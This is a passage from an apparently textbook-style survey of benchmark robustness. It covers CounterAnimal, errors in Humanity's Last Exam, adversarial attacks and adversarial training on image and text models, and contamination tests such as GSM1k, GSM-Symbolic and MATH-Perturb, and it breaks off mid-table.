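ImageNet-A was built from the errors of a network trained on ImageNet, and models like CLIP do far better on it than most networks trained on ImageNet alone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test set from the weaknesses of a CLIP model and compared both kinds of model on it. Their paper is *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, earlier titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*

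To build the CounterAnimal test set, researchers chose a number of animals from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist. They discarded the unclear photographs and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the rest and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The model recognized 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures in the sky but 42% in trees. CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

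Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the shortcuts in this set. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs gives a more modest result. ViT, followed by a letter for the size, is a transformer for images, and the other names are older or rival designs. The figures are in percent:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
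| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the adversary) | 400 million web images | 67.1 | 37.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6 | 39.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's web images | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion web images | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web images | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 5 billion filtered web images | 88.6 | 79.1 |
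| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 88.6 | 80.5 |

The CLIP model used as the adversary scores more than seven points above AlexNet on the easy photographs but below it on the hard ones. Other CLIP models are affected much less. Those that share neither the adversary's design nor its training data score about zero to five points lower on the hard photographs than ImageNet models with similar easy scores. CLIP's large advantage on tests built against ImageNet models therefore disappears on this test, but the evidence that ImageNet models are more robust is weaker.

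Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that lower accuracy on a background does not prove that a model relies on backgrounds. A vulture in a tree may be harder to see than one in the sky. The ImageNet models also lose between 8 and 20 points on the hard photographs, as we would expect if many of those photographs were harder for any model.

CounterAnimal also does not show that CLIP's earlier successes were an illusion. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests the common suspicion that they came from images in CLIP's enormous training set that were very similar to those in the ImageNet-based tests. It describes training CLIP models after removing the images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. The models lost little accuracy and still did far better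 on the shifted tests than ImageNet models of equal benchmark accuracy.

For the CLIP model ViT-B/16, better pre-training data raised accuracy on both the easy photographs and the hard, adversarial ones, with a larger gain on the hard ones, while more data of the same kind did little for either. Going from 400 million to 2 billion web images added 0.1 points on the easy photographs and 1.0 on the hard ones. Replacing the 2 billion images with a similar number that had passed a strict quality filter added 11.9 points on the easy photographs and 17.4 on the hard ones.

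### Humanity's Last Exam

Test makers now routinely screen questions against models when building tests for the strongest language models, which score above 90% on many older tests. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organized. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, about 41% of which are in mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

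A question reached human reviewers only if it passed a test against several leading models of the day. According to Scale AI, an exact-answer question passed if the models answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did no better than chance. According to the *Nature* paper on HLE, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Two rounds of expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

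The first scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. The organizers acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design. They attribute the few correct answers to luck, since a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Later models improved quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025, and in early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the questions without images. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, November 2026) gave 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools such as web search. Anthropic had released stronger models by then, so the best late-2026 score is probably higher.

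This rise resembles the one on ImageNet-A, but factors other than pre-training could explain it. The newer models reason at length before they answer, and in the organizers' tests, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. Developers of the later models also had access to the published questions.

### Wrong answers in the exam

A question with a wrong official answer passes this kind of screening easily, because a model that answers it correctly counts as having failed. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, 5% of them had wrong official answers, and no model ever matched a wrong official answer. Those 3,500 questions would all have passed and made up 27% of the 13,000 sent to the reviewers.

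The reviewers did not catch all of the errors. An audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, found that about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology conflicted with the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer in full. The organizers then did their own check. The revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, puts the figure for a similar group of questions at 18%, or 25% under a stricter standard closer to FutureHouse's.

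*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam using experts and several AI models. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left the remaining 689 unresolved. Some of the revised questions needed corrections only to the explanation, not the answer. One question with a wrong answer concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because hardware causes tiny rounding differences, but in theory the draft would always be accepted.

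They then tested models on the questions without images, before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they had changed. The accuracies are in percent:

| Model | Exam, original | Exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
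| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model in the table scored higher on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. This suggests that many of these questions had passed the screening because of their faults rather than their difficulty. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because AI models helped find the faults and propose repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

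Benchmarks other than HLE also contain errors of this kind. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmark questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. An AI model with access to authoritative sources checked about 1,000 of these questions and found the official answer wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Agreement among models against the official answer is therefore a useful warning, but in most cases the models were wrong.

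The faults in HLE lowered scores by 8 to 12 points. The seven models in the table still rank in the same order on the original and corrected exams, apart from a tie that the corrections broke.

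## Attacks fitted to each model

A test set built from one model's errors is biased against that model and closely related ones. Researchers can avoid this with model-specific attacks, which search for failures separately on each model. Each search starts from a test item the model gets right and looks for a small change that makes the model's answer wrong without changing the correct answer. An attack budget limits how much of the input may change and how long the search may run.

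Suppose two models answer the same 100 items correctly, and a search for alterations can fool each model on 50 of them. Only 20 of the 50 alterations that fool the weaker model also fool the stronger one. On a fixed set of those 50 altered items, the weaker model scores 0% and the stronger one 60%. A new search against each model leaves both at 50% on the original 100 items, which removes the advantage the stronger model had on a test built to fool the weaker one.

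Some researchers report accuracy under attack, the share of all items that a model still gets right. Others report the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has 54% accuracy under attack.

### Adversarial pre-training on images

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that pre-training could leave ordinary accuracy about the same and still make image classifiers much harder to fool. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The search had 20 steps and could change each color value in an image by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The accuracies are in percent:

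| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack here. The network with the highest ordinary accuracy misclassifies every attacked image. The other two differ by at most 0.2 points on ordinary images but by 9 to 12 points under attack.

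The gain in the last row came from adversarial pre-training. In adversarial training, a program alters the training images to fool the network as it learns, and the network trains on the altered versions. Hendrycks and colleagues used this method both to pre-train on a shrunken version of ImageNet and to fine-tune on CIFAR. They report that pre-training without an adversary gave no substantial robustness to these attacks, though it helped with other problems, such as wrong labels in the training data.

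Removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from pre-training lowered a smaller network's accuracy under attack by only about one point, so the networks did not need to have seen similar objects. A stronger search for attacks, with 100 steps and 1,000 random starting points, had a larger effect, reducing the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

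In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) combined no pre-training, ordinary pre-training and adversarial pre-training with ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning to separate the effects of the two stages. Adversarial fine-tuning accounted for most of the robustness. The best single form of adversarial pre-training added 3.83 points to CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack and roughly halved the number of passes fine-tuning needed. The gain may have been smaller than in the earlier study because Chen and colleagues pre-trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves, which added no new images.

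### Ordinary pre-training on images

When both pre-training and fine-tuning are ordinary, a higher benchmark score can come with less robustness. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared networks trained from scratch with networks of the same design that they had pre-trained on ImageNet. They give the attack budget as 0.5, presumably half a step on the 0–255 scale. In each cell below, the first accuracy is from scratch and the second is with pre-training, in percent:

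| Dataset | Ordinary images | Main search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 → 89.8 | 40.2 → 15.7 | 5.6 → 1.0 |
| Flowers | 61.3 → 92.0 | 56.0 → 27.9 | 3.5 → 11.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 → 81.3 | 53.6 → 18.6 | 3.5 → 2.5 |
| Food | 74.5 → 78.9 | 28.2 → 22.3 | 2.5 → 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 → 95.5 | 57.3 → 1.3 | 18.6 → 0.4 |

On all five datasets, pre-training raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under the main search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned networks inherit weaknesses from pre-training. As evidence, they computed patterns that made the pre-trained ImageNet network misclassify almost any image they were added to. The same patterns greatly reduced the fine-tuned networks' accuracy but hardly affected networks trained from scratch.

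The last column weakens the result for most of these datasets. With the same budget, the stronger search lowered the from-scratch network's accuracy on Pets from 40.2% to 5.6%, which suggests that much of its apparent robustness came from the main search failing to find effective attacks. On Flowers, the pre-trained network did better than the from-scratch one under the stronger search. The result is still clearest on CIFAR-10, where pre-training added almost nothing to ordinary accuracy and removed nearly all the robustness.

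Ordinary pre-training can still help prepare a network for adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports better robustness when adversarial training starts from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet images.

### Pre-training and synonym attacks on text

On text, ordinary pre-training can improve both standard and adversarial accuracy. The evidence comes from *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about how to fine-tune. The standard method adds new layers with random starting weights to a pre-trained model to produce the label. Raman and colleagues instead added a template such as "This movie is ___" to the input and trained the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the label. Both methods adjust all the model's weights.

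They tested RoBERTa-base on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The attack was TextFooler, the near-synonym search. As a check, they also trained the same architecture from random weights. The accuracies are averages over three runs, in percent:

| Fine-tuning method | Pre-trained? | BoolQ | BoolQ, attacked | AG News | AG News, attacked |
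|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layers | No | 67.0 | 14.8 | 89.5 | 13.4 |
| New layers | Yes | 80.6 | 28.2 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| One template | No | 67.5 | 11.7 | 90.1 | 12.2 |
| One template | Yes | 81.9 | 35.9 | 94.6 | 48.6 |
| Four templates | Yes | 82.0 | 42.9 | 94.3 | 51.5 |

With the standard method, pre-training added 5 points to ordinary accuracy on AG News and almost 30 to accuracy under attack. On BoolQ it added about 13 points to each. On both tasks, the benchmark gain predicted the direction of the change in accuracy under attack but not its size.

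Benchmark accuracy also didn't predict which of the two fine-tuning methods would be more robust. On AG News, prompting with four templates gave slightly lower ordinary accuracy than adding new layers, but almost nine points higher accuracy under attack. Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, prompting's average advantage was eight points. Raman and colleagues also compared models with the same ordinary accuracy and found that prompting had higher effective robustness at a range of training-set sizes.

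Without pre-training, the template had no advantage. Raman and colleagues think it helps because filling a blank resembles the pre-training task, while new random layers disturb what the model has learned. Removing the larger of the two new layers raised BoolQ accuracy under attack from 28.2% to 37.4%, which supports their explanation about new layers. The meaning of the filled-in words hardly mattered, since names such as "jack" and "john" worked about as well as words related to the labels.

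Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompting did not help BERT on HANS. This may be because their models had only a few hundred training examples, but the type of test may also matter. A synonym attack makes small changes that should not affect the answer, while HANS tests whether a model responds to changes in grammar that do affect it, so a training method could help with one and not the other.

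Some of the synonym attacks changed the right answer. Graduate students labeled BoolQ items with 85% accuracy on the originals and 74% on altered versions that had fooled a model. Accuracy under attack therefore understates how robust the models are. This matters less when comparing the two fine-tuning methods, because both faced the same kind of attack.

### Larger language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger pre-trained models are harder to fool. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were pre-trained on the same text, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. Their main attack added ten tokens (words or word fragments)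 to the end of the input, using a search to find the ten most likely to change the answer.

The models performed six classification tasks. Two were detecting spam and judging whether an IMDB film review was positive. In Helpful and Harmless, the models chose which of two conversations had the more helpful or more harmless assistant, respectively. In PasswordMatch, they judged whether two passwords were identical, and in WordLength, which of two words was longer.

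On IMDB, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest, but on WordLength larger models were not clearly harder to attack. Ordinary accuracy had risen by similar amounts on the two tasks, 9.4 points on IMDB and 8.4 on WordLength, so the benchmark gain did not predict which task would become harder to attack. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. For Qwen2.5, size gave some protection on IMDB and Harmless but none on spam.

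Howe and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by searching longer. For each model, they plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of the attack's computation, as a fraction of the computation used to pre-train that model. A slope of 2 means that ten times the computation multiplies the odds of success by 100. They then fitted a line to show how this slope changes when the model becomes ten times larger. These are Howe and colleagues' results for Pythia, with the lowest ordinary accuracy from repeated runs:

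| Task | Ordinary accuracy, smallest → largest model | Change in slope per tenfold increase in size | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 86.1 → 95.5 | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Helpful | 60.9 → 60.9 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | 59.4 → 68.8 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | 98.0 → 99.0 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| PasswordMatch | 99.5 → 99.5 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| WordLength | 87.6 → 96.0 | +0.07 | 0.02 |

A change of −0.42 would lower a slope of 2 to 1.58, so ten times the computation would multiply the odds of success by about 38 instead of 100. Only IMDB and Helpful show a clear trend. On Helpful, longer searches improved the odds of success less against larger models, even though ordinary accuracy did not improve with model size.

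Chance in pre-training may explain some of the irregularity. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an early version of the study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models from several points in the last tenth of pre-training and also varied the random seed. These changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold difference in model size did.

Newer work on related tasks also found that size alone does not make a model robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three models that score the quality of answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

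### Training against the attack

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 altered examples to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or rose, so the benchmark score would have shown little of the improvement.

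Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation because each round required more. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attack inserted its tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. Training against one attack can therefore leave a model vulnerable to a slightly different one.

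*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found a similar contrast in models that search for documents. Robustness to attack did not scale predictably with model size until the models had trained on attacked examples.

Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope of this relationship was below 1 at every model size, which means that doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides use more computation on a model of fixed size.

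That advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues to much larger models. This is an extrapolation from a few attacks and one kind of defense, and a better attack or a more efficient defense could change the balance.

### Turning attacks into a fixed test

AdvGLUE is a fixed test set built from such attacks on BERT and RoBERTa. Among the six standard pre-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between GLUE and AdvGLUE scores is 0.62. This positive correlation depends entirely on BERT. Without BERT, the correlation is −0.38, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero with only five models.

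Using BERT and RoBERTa as adversaries does not fully explain the rankings. ELECTRA was not an adversary, yet its average on AdvGLUE is lower than RoBERTa's. Its weaknesses also depended on the kind of alteration:

| Model | GLUE | Typos | Near-synonyms | Distracting additions | Items from ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 22.8 |
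| ALBERT | 91.9 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 49.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 42.2 | 17.1 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 13.5 |

ELECTRA does badly on typos and synonyms but ties for the best score on the human-written items from ANLI. RoBERTa scores 25 points higher than BERT on typos but only 3 points higher on the ANLI items, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance because there are just 193 items. So the same GLUE gain can come with a large improvement against one kind of attack and little or none against another.

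### Worst cases and averages

Suppose each test item has 10,000 permitted alterations and a model classifies all but one of them correctly. Its accuracy would be about 99.99% on a fixed set with one randomly chosen alteration per item, but 0% under a search that tried every alteration. The second figure may matter more for a spam filter, because a spammer can keep trying new wordings until one gets through. Average accuracy on a fixed set does not measure how easily someone could find such a failure.

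Accuracy under attack does not measure how often a model fails when nobody is trying to fool it. In the example, the model would be wrong on one random alteration in 10,000. A search also does not usually identify which skill the model lacks, whereas a low score on the HANS counterexamples suggests that the model relies on a particular shortcut.

A fixed set is also easier to check, because people can verify its labels once and then test every model on the same items. A fresh search for each model produces new items, which may have new labeling errors. A search can also miss failures that exist. On Pets, a network seemed to withstand many attacks, but a better search with the same budget removed most of its remaining accuracy.

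## Tests of recent language models on altered and adversarial benchmarks

Most of the studies so far fine-tuned each model on one task, then tested it on held-out data from the same source and on harder data from elsewhere. People usually prompt the strongest recent language models without fine-tuning them on the task.

Recent language models have learned from trillions of words from many sources, so they may have no single training distribution. Many benchmarks are also public, and their questions can end up in the pre-training data (contamination). A higher score can then come from memory instead of skill. Developers also train models further after pre-training, for example to follow instructions, so pre-training alone doesn't explain their gains.

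Newly written problems of the same kind and difficulty as a benchmark's can separate memorization from skill. Suppose models A and B both score 76% on the benchmark. Model A can solve 76% of all problems of this kind. Model B has memorized the answers to 20% of the benchmark and can solve 70% of the rest. On the new problems, A still scores 76%, but B drops to 70%.

Most altered benchmarks are not adversarial in the way ANLI and ImageNet-A are, because their items were not chosen for having fooled a model. Lower accuracy on an altered benchmark than on the original can mean that the models had memorized the original questions, that the new questions are harder, or that the models have a real weakness.

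### A twin for grade-school mathematics

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match it, called GSM1k. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and needs to work out what price to sell each share for to make $24.

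Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved each new problem, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They then dropped problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of the problems in either set.

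Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and many small open models. Grouping the published results by GSM8K score gives these averages:

| GSM8K score | Models | Average drop on GSM1k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 19 | 1.3 |
| 40% to 70% | 16 | 4.3 |
| 70% to 85% | 17 | 1.6 |
| Above 85% | 11 | 0.9 |

The drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was largest for models with mid-range GSM8K scores, perhaps because the weakest models had few correct answers to lose. It nearly disappeared for the highest-scoring models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k.

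The drops for individual models are less certain. They can vary by three or four points either way depending on which problems happen to be chosen. Changing the prompt also shrank the drop for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B from 6.2 points to 2.3, but the drop for Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, stayed just above 7.

No model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, although GSM8K scores ranged from 1% to 93%. A model's GSM8K score was therefore a good guide to both its accuracy and its rank on new problems of the same kind.

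Memorization of test questions seems to explain part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, which tends to be higher for text a model has trained on. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.36). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet those models had hardly any drop.

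Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. A model that has seen the questions may still have learned the skill they test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it was the only model Mistral trained without the test questions. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the benchmark.

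### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. The new numbers stayed close to the original range, so the arithmetic was not much harder.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their score range on the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names did. Stronger models did not always have smaller drops. The drop was negligible for both GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3 8B, and larger for Gemma 2 9B and the Phi-3 models.

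Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as an explanation. The original questions may instead have had easier numbers by chance. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so the 21 higher scores are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

GSM-Symbolic emphasizes how much scores varied between versions of its test. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance could produce gaps of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any question, its highest and lowest scores on 50 tests of 100 questions will typically differ by about 18 points. The variation does show that a model can solve a problem with one set of numbers and fail it with another.

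Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%. Distracting sentences had also reduced the accuracy of the reading-comprehension models that Jia and Liang tested in 2017.

### Automatic changes to the numbers

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) altered arithmetic problems automatically, without hand-written templates, in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. They had a language model turn each problem into a formula and checked that the formula gave the original answer. The model then proposed new numbers and edits to the text, and a program calculated the new answer from the formula.

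In one original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

They tested three open models on GSM8K and on two sets of mostly shorter problems, MAWPS and MultiArith. The accuracies are in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | Altered GSM8K | MAWPS | Altered MAWPS | MultiArith | Altered MultiArith |
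|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 94.3 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 83.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| Gemma4 (31 billion) | 81.4 | 74.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 |

Some altered scores are higher than the originals because Barker and colleagues altered only problems that GPT-OSS had solved. For the same reason, they measure each model's drop from 100%. On GSM8K, this gives drops of 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma4. The last two figures are too large because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4 had not solved all of the original problems.

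The published totals allow a better estimate. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it must have solved 80% to 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the altered problems were typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's real drop was 6 to 12 points. The same calculation gives a drop of 1 to 7 points for DeepSeek-R1. Even the reported drop for GPT-OSS may be slightly too large, since some of its correct answers to the original problems may have been lucky.

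Other faults could exaggerate the drops. Only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K problems passed the automatic checks, partly because a longer problem may mention the same quantity in several places, and some of those that passed may still be inconsistent. The original scores also look low. Gemma4 scored 81%, below the 89% that the much older Claude 2.1 scored in the GSM1k tests. Barker and colleagues warn that some apparent failures may be long answers that broke off early or that their program could not read.

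Three models are too few to tell whether the drop shrinks as the original score rises. GPT-OSS had the highest original score, but it seems to have lost more than DeepSeek-R1. The models rank in the same order on the original and altered versions of all three benchmarks, though Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 are only one problem apart on altered MultiArith.

### Problems that need a different method

A model might also memorize a method and apply it where it no longer works. Changing the numbers in a problem does not test for this, because the old method still gives the right answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Both versions change the wording as little as possible and have a new answer. The original method still works for the first version,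 but the second requires a different, harder method.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The probability falls to 1/36 because the second presenter must be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the harder version as the original and answered 1/12.

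Twelve doctoral students wrote the problems, and another annotator checked each answer. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without tools, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Original | Same method | Different method | Drop from original to different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
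| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| MAmmoTH2 8B | 12.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. As on GSM1k, models with mid-range scores lose the most percentage points. On the probit scale, however, the 18 models lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.95 and an R² of about 0.96, so the drop on that scale is about the same size for weak and strong models. A model on the line that scores 60% on the original problems would score about 34% on those that need a different method, and one that scores 90% would score about 71%.

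Gains on the original problems predicted gains on the altered ones well, even though the changes were meant to defeat a memorized method. This is another case of accuracy on the line. Five of the six models trained specially for mathematics fell below the line, as we would expect if their training had fitted them to the benchmark. With only 279 problems, though, chance could explain most of these differences.

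The new problems are also harder, so the drop does not measure memorization alone. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to a memorized method or question. If that sample is typical, such errors account for about half of the model's 15.8-point drop. But with only 20 errors sampled, the true share of errors due to memorization could easily be 20% or 60%.

The altered problems that keep the original solution method show memorization more clearly. They are based on problems from both the training and test sets of MATH. MetaMath 13B, which was fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On the altered versions, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so nearly all of its advantage on the training problems had come from memorization. o1-mini solved 93.9%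 of the training problems and 94.8% of the test problems in their original form, and 93.3% and 97.4% in their altered form.

Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped nearly every model when the same method still solved the altered problem. When the method no longer worked, the solved example corrected some errors but caused others, and most models gained less than five points overall.

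### Giving every model the same preparation

Contamination is part of the wider problem that models are unequally prepared for a benchmark, since one may have trained on thousands of similar questions and another on none. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training data before testing it. They tested 61 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks.

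They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. With prompting alone, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Three of the 24 benchmarks were adversarially constructed. ANLI came from model-in-the-loop collection, and the makers of HellaSwag and WinoGrande used adversarial filtering. Their rankings agreed with the MNLI ranking at least as well as those of an average pair of benchmarks after fine-tuning:

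| Rankings compared | τ with prompting alone | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
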